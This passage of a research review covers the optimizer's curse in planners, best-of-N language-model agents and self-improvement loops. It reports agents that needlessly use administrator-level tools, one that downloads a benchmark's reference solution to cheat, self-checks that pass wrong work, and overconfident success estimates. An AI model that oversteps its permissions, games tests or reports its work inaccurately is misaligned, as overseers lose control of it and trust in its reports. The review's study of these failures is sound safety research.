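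J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The paper proves that when a planner can choose from a large enough set of policies, such a pair exists for essentially every model whose ranking of the policies differs from the true ranking. The proof doesn't establish how large the loss is or whether a search would find the pair. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which no reversal can exceed a chosen size.

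In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often real searches find such errors. They tested planners that use released world models to reach a goal shown in an image. These planners score each plan by a predicted cost, roughly the distance from the goal at the end of the plan. The researchers ran the full search and executed the planner's current plan in a simulator after every iteration.

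In a task called Wall, the agent has to pass through a door to the next room. The cross-entropy method's plans succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60. Yet the predicted cost fell throughout the 30-iteration search. At iteration 10, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20 only 44% did, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors.

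Tian and colleagues traced the errors on Wall to mislabeled training data, in which the recorded positions moved only half as far as the agent did in the images. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Correcting the labels and retraining the model raised success to 82%. This is unusually direct evidence that a specific model error caused the bad choices. The table compares this fix with remedies that don't change the model.

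| Planner on Wall, 30 iterations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 39% |
| Actions limited to the range in the data | 52% |
| Stopped at its best iteration | 56% |
| Penalty on disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Model retrained on corrected labels | 82% |

The round-trip check uses a small network that takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total movement command that would connect them. The planner penalizes a plan whose actions don't match this estimate. The disagreement penalty helped less, possibly because models trained on the same wrong labels share much of the error.

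Exploitation was far from universal. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier iteration had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The check brought no significant gain in those six, and in one of them success fell from 67% to 52%. Feedback also helped a great deal. When the agent stopped each search after 10 iterations and planned a second time from where it ended up, it solved 88% of the Wall problems without the check and 89% with it. These tasks have no hazards, so the agent loses only time when its first plan fails.

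Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* that a more accurate model often doesn't lead to better choices. They fixed sets of 128 candidate plans, executed every plan in a simulator, and checked which one each model would have picked. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 configurations but significantly improved the picks in only seven. In one configuration, the error fell by 23% and most of the picks changed, but 13% got better and 16% got worse. Much of the error was shared by all the candidates in a given situation, so removing it didn't change their ranking.

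Adding candidates also helped much less when the planner scored them with the model than when it used their true outcomes. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the optimizer's curse among the nearly tied candidates that a search gathers. Averaging three separately trained models and penalizing disagreement among them raised the success rate on a pushing task from 89.6% to 92.0%. A single model with three times as many candidates reached 89.3%.

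### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Disagreement penalties have a longer history in offline learning, where an agent may train entirely on a model's predictions. *MOPO* (2020) lowers each predicted reward in proportion to the model's uncertainty u:

penalized reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

With λ at 1, a ledge path with a predicted reward of 6 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 3, while a corridor with a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 4.8, so the agent takes the corridor. In *MOPO*'s ablation, agents with either of two penalties earned much more reward than agents with none. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that such penalties were good at detecting where the model's predictions were wrong, but less accurate at detecting situations unlike the records. The two don't always coincide, because a model sometimes predicts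 unfamiliar situations correctly.

Whether the penalty also discourages counting on luck depends on how the designer measures u. In the two-action example, models that had learned the true odds would all agree, so a penalty based on disagreement would be zero. A planner searching for the best trajectory would still choose action 1. The other penalty in *MOPO* uses the spread that each model predicts, which includes outcome randomness. The two actions have standard deviations of 10 and 1, so their best trajectories would score 10 − 10λ and 6 − λ. The planner would switch to action 2 once λ exceeded 0.44. But this penalty would also discourage an action whose results vary harmlessly.

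Return-conditioned policies can use uncertainty too. *An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios* (2025) reports that its method had the lowest collision rate of those it tested at a simulated roundabout. The method measures estimation uncertainty, so it offers no obvious protection when the model's probabilities are accurate but the designer conditions the policy on a return that requires good luck.

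A designer can also give the planner a safety constraint, but if the constraint is learned, the search can exploit its errors too. Younger (2026) warns in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* that optimizers seek out inputs where a model wrongly predicts high returns or complete safety. Younger's planner requires a learned estimate of the distance to the nearest hazard to stay above a margin at every step. In two simulated navigation tasks, it had fewer violations than sampling planners that drew 128 times as many sequences, but the difference was not significant. It was much less safe when it didn't start from a sampled plan. The planner can certify only that a plan meets the constraint within the model.

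## Language-model agents that choose among actions they score themselves

A language-model agent can search for a good action even without a model of its environment. It writes several possible actions and picks one by score, which is called best-of-N selection. Each turn has five steps:

1. The agent reads the task and the record of what it has done so far.
2. It proposes N candidate actions, such as shell commands.
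3. A scorer rates the candidates.
4. The agent executes the one with the highest score.
5. It adds the result to the record and starts again.

The agent may score the actions itself, or the scores may come from a second language model or a learned reward model, a network trained to predict how good an action is. The winning score tends to be too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Feedback corrects little of this overestimate because the agent executes only one candidate per turn and often can't go back to try the others.

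### When to act and when to ask

Suppose an agent gains 1 if an action succeeds, loses 3 if it fails, and gets 0 if it asks a person what to do. An action with success probability p is worth p − 3(1 − p), so the agent should act only if p is above 0.75. If it has four candidate actions, each with a true success probability of 0.7, taking any of them is worth −0.2, so the agent should ask.

The agent's scores are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.10. A single candidate scores above 0.75 when its error exceeds 0.05, or half a standard deviation, which happens 31% of the time. The agent acts if at least one of its four candidates scores above 0.75, which happens 77% of the time. Because the four actions are equally good, the whole loss comes from acting when the agent should have stopped.

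In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. The same model usually writes all the candidates from the same record, so if it misreads the task, every candidate may contain the same mistake. The table shows how often the agent acts under different assumptions.

| Errors in the scores | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 31% | 77% | 95% |
| Half of the variance shared | 31% | 60% | 73% |
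| Entirely shared | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Independent, and every score 0.10 too high | 69% | 99% | almost 100% |

If the errors are entirely shared, extra candidates make no difference. But sharing them only helps if they average zero. When every score is also 0.10 too high, the agent usually acts even with one candidate.

Different models can share errors too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to predict, before any work began, whether coding attempts would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Comparing one model's prediction with another's would therefore rarely have revealed the mistake.

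Scorers can also respond to features that have nothing to do with quality. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added such features to an inferior option and asked models to pick the best of five. In a recruitment test where the best applicant met one more of three criteria than the others, GPT-4o picked that applicant 85% of the time. This fell to 61.5% when an inferior applicant's file contained an instruction to hire them. The instruction had no effect when the best applicant led by two criteria.

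### Selecting an action at every turn

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested action selection on 89 computer-terminal tasks. Two models, K2-Horizon and the smaller Qwen3.6, proposed four or eight actions per turn. A stronger model, either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read them all and picked the one it judged most likely to make correct, genuine progress. It gave a short reason for its choice but no numerical score, so the study could not measure score inflation.

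Bhandari and colleagues also derive when selection helps:

improvement = average of (g − ε) / (1 − γ)

Here g is how much better the best candidate is, on average, than the action the agent would have taken without selection. The selection error ε is how far the selected action falls short of the best candidate, and γ is the discount factor. For example, suppose four candidates have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.675. The best candidate exceeds that average by 0.225. A selector that picks the 0.7 candidate loses 0.2 of that, leaving a gain of 0.025.

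So selection can help even if the selector often misses the best action. But the formula compares selection only with the agent's usual behavior. In the act-or-ask example, the four actions are equally good, so g and ε are both zero, yet the agent loses by acting.

The next table shows how attempts ended, averaged over the two selectors. A wrong submission means the agent declared the task finished but its work failed the tests.

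| Agent | Candidates | Passed | Wrong submission | Ran out of context | Hit time limit | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 20.2% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 19.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 20.9% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 44.9% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 38.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
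| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

Selection raised Qwen3.6's pass rate by reducing wrong submissions, and K2-Horizon's by reducing stalls. K2-Horizon's rate of wrong submissions hardly changed, so selection would not have made it much safer if a wrong submission meant putting a broken system into service.

Selection also changed what the agents did. Compared with a random pick from the same candidates, the selectors favored actions that edited files, ran tests or installed packages, and avoided actions that only read files. Edits can do damage that reading a file cannot, though tests can reveal it. Attempts took about 40% fewer turns with four candidates and about 50% fewer with eight, but used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens.

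To look for harmful behavior, Bhandari and colleagues had a language model review attempts at 36 hard tasks. It flagged risky actions taken without approval in 3% of K2-Horizon's attempts without selection and 4% with it. For Qwen3.6, the rate was 10% without selection and 3% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a sample this small would probably miss a rare disaster.

In one failed attempt, neither selection nor testing caught the error. The task was to merge three data files into a report with specified labels. Qwen3.6 passed every time without selection. With selection, five of its eight candidates used the right labels but did not run their scripts, and Kimi-K3 selected one that ran its script but used the wrong labels. The agent then checked the report against the same wrong labels, and Kimi-K3 approved the submission because the check had passed.

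In another case, the agent cheated on an ambiguous task. The selector picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, then picked others that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. A reviewing model found cheating in only 0.7% of passing attempts with selection and 0.9% without it.

### Predicted and actual success

Kaddour and colleagues measured the error in self-scores on 100 difficult software tasks. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it, and after seeing the finished code. In an adversarial version of the final review, they prompted the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows how far the average estimate exceeded the true success rate, in percentage points.

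| Model | True success rate | Before the work | After the work | Adversarial review | Lower of before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 | +39 | +26 | +29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | +55 | +40 | +54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | +34 | +20 | +26 |

These errors are much larger than the 0.10 in the act-or-ask example, and they appear without any selection among candidates. The estimates also did little to separate successes from failures. After the work, the chance that a random success had a higher estimate than a random failure was between 51% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. (Stronger models have come out since, so current agents may be better calibrated.)

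Watching the work did not reliably help either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. But it fell by similar amounts whether the attempts succeeded or failed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that earlier Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The difference may be because Kaddour and colleagues prompted an observer to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for its own estimate.

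### Cautious agents that accept bad bets

Barkan and colleagues also tested how these beliefs affect decisions. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model stated its chance of success before each decision and could see the results of its earlier contracts. It could solve only half of the tasks, so accepting everything and declining everything both averaged zero. Accepting only the tasks it could solve would have averaged 50 cents per contract.

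Every model overestimated its chances, even after repeated failures. But given those estimates, its decisions were close to rational. Each model largely kept to a threshold, accepting contracts when its stated chance of success was above it. From the thresholds, Barkan and colleagues worked out how much each model disliked risk. If an agent with no profit so far requires an 80% chance, it must be indifferent at that point:

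0.8 × (value of gaining $1) + 0.2 × (value of losing $1) = 0

It therefore weighs losing a dollar four times as heavily as gaining one. A risk-neutral agent would accept anything above 50%. All the models were risk-averse by this measure.

Many of the agents accepted too many contracts even though they were cautious, so their preferences can't explain the excess. They took bad bets because they overestimated their chances of success. This is some of the clearest evidence that optimistic estimates can produce risk-seeking behavior in language-model agents.

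The threshold also helps explain why a small correction can have a large effect. Suppose an agent's threshold is 80%, and its estimates are normally distributed around 85% with a standard deviation of 8 points. It accepts 73% of contracts. If experience lowers the average estimate to 77%, it accepts only 35%, because many of its estimates were just above the threshold. A risk-neutral agent with the same estimates would accept nearly every contract before and after the correction.

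Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved much like the cautious agent. Its estimated chance of success fell only slightly over the nine contracts, but the share it accepted fell to about half, and its profits rose. It hardly improved at predicting which tasks it could solve, so the gain came mainly from accepting fewer contracts. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero.

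The prompt may explain part of the drop, since it described failing an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence and included an instruction to be more judicious. The stakes were also small and imaginary, so the experiment doesn't show what the same agents would do near a hazard.

### More powerful tools than the task needs

Agents also make hazardous choices in studies that did not measure the agents' confidence. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents six simulated tools for each of 544 tasks. Each tool could complete the task, but three had broader powers than necessary, such as administrator access or the ability to skip an approval step. The lower-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary faults, such as connection errors.

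Six of the eleven models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks, and Qwen3-8B did so in 65%. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 tasks, or about 10%. It chose the powerful tool first in only 5 of those tasks, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures reduce an agent's confidence in the weaker tools. If so, the agent could be overestimating the powerful tool, underestimating the weaker ones, or both. But the choice could also arise without any estimation error. An agent that cares only about finishing the task has no reason to prefer a less powerful tool, and picking at random would select a powerful tool first in half of cases. Two connection errors are also some evidence that a third tool will fail. Yang and colleagues show that agents make the hazardous choice but leave its cause open.

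Ordinary safety training did not reliably help. It cut one model's score for carrying out harmful requests from 42% to 7%, but the same model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50% to 61%. Instructions to prefer the least powerful tool helped, though less so after failures. Training that rewarded agents for trying the weaker tools first worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 65% to 27%. Because this training targeted the choice of tool directly, its success doesn't show whether the agent's estimates caused the problem.

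### Separate scorers and adversarial review

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compared ways of choosing among eight complete attempts at a task. Self-certainty scores an attempt by how confident the model was in its own words. Progress advantage compares the trained model with an earlier version of itself:

score = log( probability after training / probability before training )

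If training raised the probability of an action from 0.1 to 0.4, the score is 1.39. If it lowered another action's probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the score is −0.22. The two actions are now equally likely, but only the first has a positive score, because training made it more likely than before. The table gives average success rates over four sets of tasks.

| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
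|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Highest self-certainty | 29.0% | 51.5% |
| Best of three trained reward models | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Highest progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

Choosing by self-certainty was worse than choosing at random, and the separate reward models barely beat random choice. Progress advantage did much better. Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining its scores for each task, which may inflate its results, but it also beat the alternatives with a single fixed method. Separate scorers did help in Bhandari and colleagues' study, but they were stronger than the agents they guided. A separate scorer therefore helps only if it is good at judging these particular actions.

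Separate scorers can be just as overconfident as agents that score their own actions. In a small test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT and Gemini both overestimated the chance of success, whichever model had written the code. Both also rated GPT's code higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

Adversarial review reduced overconfidence in all three models. The share of failed attempts that reviewers rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. An agent that submitted its work only when the estimate was at least 70% would have submitted fewer failures, but Kaddour and colleagues did not use the estimates to control any action.

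For GPT, the adversarial prompt lowered the estimates for successes and failures by almost the same amount, which can correct only errors about whether to act or stop. A simple statistical recalibration of GPT's ordinary estimates brought them much closer to the true success rates than adversarial review did. But the ordinary estimates separated successes from failures so poorly that most of the recalibrated ones were presumably near GPT's average success rate of 35%. An agent using the recalibrated estimates with a threshold of 0.75 would therefore ask almost every time. For Gemini and Claude, adversarial review lowered the estimates more for failures than for successes, which would be more useful, but neither difference was statistically significant.

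### Calibration training

An agent that trains on its own ratings of its actions can learn to repeat the ones it overrates. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a text game about cooking a meal. After each game, a small language model rated each of its own actions as useful or not, and these ratings became part of its reward. The model rated checking its inventory as useful 81% of the time, even though repeated checks made no progress.

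The calibration method adds a reward that depends on the gap between two numbers. One is the fraction of the available score the agent earned, and the other is based on its average rating of its own actions:

calibration reward = 2 × clip(1.2 − 2 × gap) − 1

The clip function limits its input to between 0 and 1, so the reward is 1 for a gap of up to 0.1, 0 for a gap of 0.35, and −1 for a gap of 0.6 or more.

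| Training | Share of actions that checked the inventory | Success on new games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 17.2% |
| With self-scores | 24.3% | 25.6% |
| With self-scores and calibration | 14.3% | 28.9% |

Training on the self-scores raised success, so they contained useful information. But the agent also wasted nearly a quarter of its actions on one it overrated. Calibration reduced that waste and raised the ratings' agreement with human labels from 66% to 72%. This evidence comes from an intervention, but the overrated action was useless rather than harmful, and the agent could always play another game.

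### Pessimistic rules and stricter thresholds

A pessimistic best-of-N rule would lower the winning score, or raise the threshold for acting, as the number of candidates grows. In the act-or-ask example with independent errors, raising the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.835 brings the chance of acting with four candidates back down from 77% to 31%. With eight candidates, the threshold would have to be about 0.87 to have the same effect. The rule would also make the agent somewhat less likely to act when it should. If all four actions truly succeeded 80% of the time, the agent would act 84% of the time instead of 99%.

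Another option is to rescore the top candidate before deciding whether to act. If the new score's error is independent of the first, the agent acts 31% of the time, however many candidates there are. But neither method corrects an overestimate that all the scores share. If every score is 0.10 too high, an agent with four candidates and a threshold of 0.835 still acts 84% of the time.

The closest tests used other forms of pessimism. Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of the estimates made before and after the work, which reduced overconfidence for GPT and Claude but hardly changed it for Gemini. But the higher estimate was better at separating successes from failures for GPT and Claude. Oh and colleagues found that scoring each attempt by its worst step worked well for choosing among them. Neither study adjusted the scores for the number of candidates or measured unsafe actions.

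Irreversible actions should need a higher score because failure costs more. If success gains 1 and failure loses L, the agent should act only when

p > L / (L + 1)

With L at 3 the threshold is 0.75, and with L at 30 it is 0.97. These thresholds are correct if the estimates are accurate, but they offer little protection against the estimates Kaddour and colleagues measured. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, so they would have cleared the higher threshold on most tasks, although Gemini succeeded on 22% of tasks. None of these studies tested a stricter threshold for irreversible actions. Yang and colleagues' training comes closest, because it taught agents to try weaker tools before more powerful ones.

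### Measuring the whole chain

To show that selection makes an agent unsafe through inflated scores, a study would have to measure the error in the scores, how selection changes that error, what the agent then does, and whether the result is harmful. The table shows which of these each study covered.

| Study | Error in scores | Selection among candidates | Decision or action | Outcome measured |
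|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Task success, and risky actions in a small sample |
| Oh and colleagues | No | Yes | Which attempt to keep | Task success |
| Tang and colleagues | Only through its effect on choices | Yes | Yes | Choosing a worse option |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Task success |
| Barkan and colleagues | Yes | No | Accept or decline | Simulated losses |
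| Yao and colleagues | Yes | No, the scores shaped training | Yes | Wasted actions and task success |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Unneeded privileges in a simulation |

None of these seven studies measured every step from optimistic value estimates to risk-seeking behavior. Barkan and colleagues came closest by recording their models' beliefs, decisions and losses, but the models considered one task at a time and faced no hazard.

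A direct test could give an agent simulated tasks with known success rates and always allow it to ask for help. Failure on some tasks would cause serious damage. The experimenter would vary the number of candidate actions while keeping their quality the same. If the errors in the agent's scores are mostly independent, it should act more often as the number of candidates grows, and rescoring the highest-scoring action should reverse the increase. If the errors are mostly shared, as the agreement between Kaddour and colleagues' three models suggests, adding candidates should have little effect, and an overconfident agent would act too often even with one candidate.

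## Language-model systems that keep whichever change scored best

When an agent picks an overrated action, the mistake usually affects one task. Some language-model systems also choose among changes to themselves, and a bad change can affect every later task. The change may be to the system's instructions, its memory, its tools or the code around the model. Such systems usually work in a loop:

1. A model, often the one being improved, reads the current version and some of its failures, and writes several changed versions.
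2. The system scores each version on a small set of test items.
3. It keeps the version with the highest score if that version beats the current one.
4. It starts again from the version it kept, usually with the same test items.

Researchers call the rule in step 3 greedy acceptance. The current version is the incumbent, and the test items are the selection set.

### Three parts of a measured gain

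Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model each candidate's measured gain over the incumbent as a sum:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

The candidates' true gains vary around an average μ with standard deviation s. The shared error is the same for every candidate because all are compared with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent happened to do badly on those items, every candidate looks better than it is. Each candidate also has its own error, with standard deviation e, due to luck.

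The shared error affects only whether the best-scoring candidate beats the incumbent, while the own errors also distort the ranking. On fresh items, the measured gain of the best-scoring candidate is too high on average by

(1 − h) κ √(s² + e²), where h = s²/(s² + e²)

Here κ is the average value of the largest of K standard normal errors, which is 1.03 for four candidates, and h is the shrinkage factor from the optimizer's curse.

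Suppose s is 6 points of accuracy and the own error is 8 points with 16 test items. The highest-scoring of four candidates then scores 10.3 points above the average candidate, but only 3.7 of those points are real. If the average change lowers accuracy by 8 points, the winner appears to gain 2.3 points but actually loses 4.3. With 256 items, the own error falls to 2 points and the overstatement drops from 6.6 points to about 0.7.

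Accepting only apparent improvements adds to the bias. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the measurement error averages zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. The change passes only if the error exceeds 5 points, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 7.6 points, so the system records an average gain of 2.6 points.

### Recorded gains and real gains

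Hu and Tang tested loops in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, starting from a single sentence and producing four rewrites per generation. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items to estimate its true effect.

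On TREC, most first rewrites helped. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. When 16 items were used to pick the winner, its real lead over the average candidate was 1% to 51% of its measured lead.

The selection model predicted the size of this effect well when Hu and Tang gave it the effects measured in the same runs. They also ran a harder test with estimates from separate pilot runs. For changes accepted in the first generation with 16 items, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, close to the observed 9.1. It was less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77, it predicted 7.0 points, but the actual overstatement was 12.9.

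A pre-registered study then compared selection sets of different sizes, with eight runs per setting. The table shows the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. Inflation is the final version's selection score minus its held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
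| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Inflation fell in every setting, although the drop on Banking77 was just short of statistical significance. The larger set produced clearly better instructions only on TREC. On Banking77, the loops with 16 items recorded an average gain of 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

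A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had the same problem when it started from a good instruction. With 16 items, its recorded gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but its held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by 0.2 on Banking77.

Hu and Tang also tested two published optimizers, GEPA, which rewrites instructions after reviewing failures, and MIPROv2, which searches a fixed pool of proposed instructions. With 16 validation items, GEPA's validation scores showed a gain of 45.0 points on TREC when the true gain was 18.5, an overstatement of about 26 points. MIPROv2's largest overstatement was about 7 points, on Banking77, where its scores showed a gain of 5 points but accuracy fell by 1.6. (GEPA's own paper reports accuracy on separate test items, so this bias does not affect its published gains.)

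With 256 validation items instead of 16, MIPROv2's true gain on TREC rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points, but GEPA's hardly changed. For the same number of evaluations, GEPA built a pool of 91 candidates with the small set and only 9 with the large one. The wider search with the small set may have made up for its noisier choices.

### How a lucky incumbent blocks later changes

Suppose an incumbent is right 60% of the time but, by luck, answered 12 of the 16 selection items correctly. A candidate that is right 65% of the time needs at least 13 correct answers to replace it, and has a 13% chance of getting them if its results are independent of the incumbent's. If the incumbent had answered only 10 correctly, the candidate would have had a 49% chance of replacing it.

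Most of Hu and Tang's loops never rescored the version they had kept on new items, so nothing corrected its lucky score. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in.

Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. In the runs where they scored every rewrite on held-out items, the share that appeared to help on the selection set fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20, while the share that helped on held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%. However, most of the remaining improvements were too small for the held-out test to detect reliably, so it is unclear whether the loops missed real gains.

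Lock-in can also help by blocking harmful changes. In one setting, when Hu and Tang drew new selection items every generation, the system accepted twice as many changes as when it reused the same items, but its final gain was smaller (14.4 points versus 21.3). This result is tentative because there were only three runs of each kind.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that a change must pass before the system keeps it. The candidate and the incumbent answer the same items, and the test ignores any item that both get right or both get wrong. The test starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the candidate at each remaining item, so the stake grows by half when the candidate wins and halves when it loses. The system accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake averages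 at most 1 at every step, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

This limit applies to each candidate separately, no matter how early the test stops. A run that tests 100 useless changes could still accept up to five of them on average.

In one experiment, ZayxShawn gave small Qwen models a harmful instruction that a proposed edit could remove. Greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no improvement on a separate set of questions. PACE accepted only the one real improvement. In a second experiment with no large improvement available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made fewer than one change per run, and accuracy stayed about the same.

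Hu and Tang tried two other rules. The first is a Bayesian rule that accepts a change only if its expected true gain is positive, using a pilot run to estimate μ and s. If the candidates share no error, the measured gain must exceed

−μe²/s²

This is the same safety margin that shrinkage produces, with the incumbent as the safe option. In the four-candidate example, the margin is 14.2 points with 16 items and 0.9 points with 256. The second rule, select-then-confirm, picks a winner on half the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.

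On single decisions with 16 fresh items, the Bayesian rule gained 0.77 points more than greedy acceptance, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. About 59% of the changes it accepted were harmful, nearly the same share as under greedy acceptance.

The advantage disappeared over whole runs that reused items. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance across 32 pairs of runs, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead. Select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind, and neither difference was statistically significant. An ordinary significance test did much worse on TREC, finishing 7.4 points behind with the smaller model and 12.3 behind with the larger.

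These results are compatible with PACE's success. ZayxShawn's planted improvement was worth more than 50 points, so even a strict test could detect it. PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses, which smaller improvements rarely achieve on 16 items. When Hu and Tang tested PACE on single decisions of that size, it gained almost nothing. (They did not run the published version over whole loops.)

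Which rule is better also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Hu and Tang's measure counts losing a point of accuracy and missing a chance to gain one as equally bad. If a harmful change could delete customer data, a rule that misses many improvements might still be the right choice.

### Measuring the result on fresh items

A system can keep greedy acceptance and still report its progress more accurately. Hu and Tang scored the first version and a late one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop itself uses. In loops with 16 selection items, this audit removed the average bias of 10.8 points from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The true gain in these runs averaged 6.2 points, so a single audit of this size often can't show whether a system improved.

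Shrinking each accepted gain using noise estimates from the loop's own records also removed most of the average bias. But it left biases of −8.5 to +5.8 points within individual settings, because shrinking cannot remove the shared error.

SIREN, from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, is another method for reporting results. PACE decides which changes a system keeps during the search, while SIREN starts after the search and estimates how well the finalists perform:

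1. It freezes the list of finalists and takes a separate pool of test items.
2. It splits the pool in two and uses one part to give higher weights to better-scoring finalists.
3. It measures the weighted average accuracy on the other part.
4. It averages the results over several splits and calculates a confidence interval.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven models. The winner's score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN's average estimate was within 0.2 points of it. But the reference weights the finalists the same way SIREN does, which is nearly equally. For example, finalists with accuracies of 40% and 30% would get weights of about 52% and 48%. SIREN therefore estimates something close to the average finalist's accuracy, and the winner's score may exceed the reference partly because the winner really is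 better than average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes estimation error with differences between reporting rules. Someone who plans to deploy only the winner would learn more from a fresh test of it.

Fresh items don't remove every source of false progress. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reevaluated agents that learn by writing notes to a memory. When the researchers shuffled the order of the tasks, performance fell by 4.5% instead of rising by the expected 1.5%. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared evolved agent code with using more computation on each task. The evolved code did no better on a set of computer-terminal tasks and generalized poorly to new ones, but it helped on some games when the search targeted a specific task.

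### Improving the proposals

If most proposed changes are harmful, making better proposals may help more than setting a stricter rule for accepting them. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the search for better agent code as a case of the optimizer's curse. Their coding agent keeps a file of beliefs about how edits affect performance. It predicts which tasks will improve before testing an edit, and revises the file afterwards based on the results.

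For example, one edit fixed five tasks in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing and other tools, but broke four others by replacing correct answers. The coding agent then restricted the edit to cases with no usable answer. Five more tasks passed, and no previously passing task failed.

On held-out tasks from five benchmarks, this method's pass rates were 2.2 to 15.2 points higher than those of the same search without the file. On GAIA, its lead was 15.0 points on the tasks used for selection and 15.2 on the held-out ones. The inflation was therefore almost the same with and without the file, so the method seems to help by producing better edits. The results for two memory benchmarks are less certain because Chen and colleagues chose which versions to report partly by held-out score.

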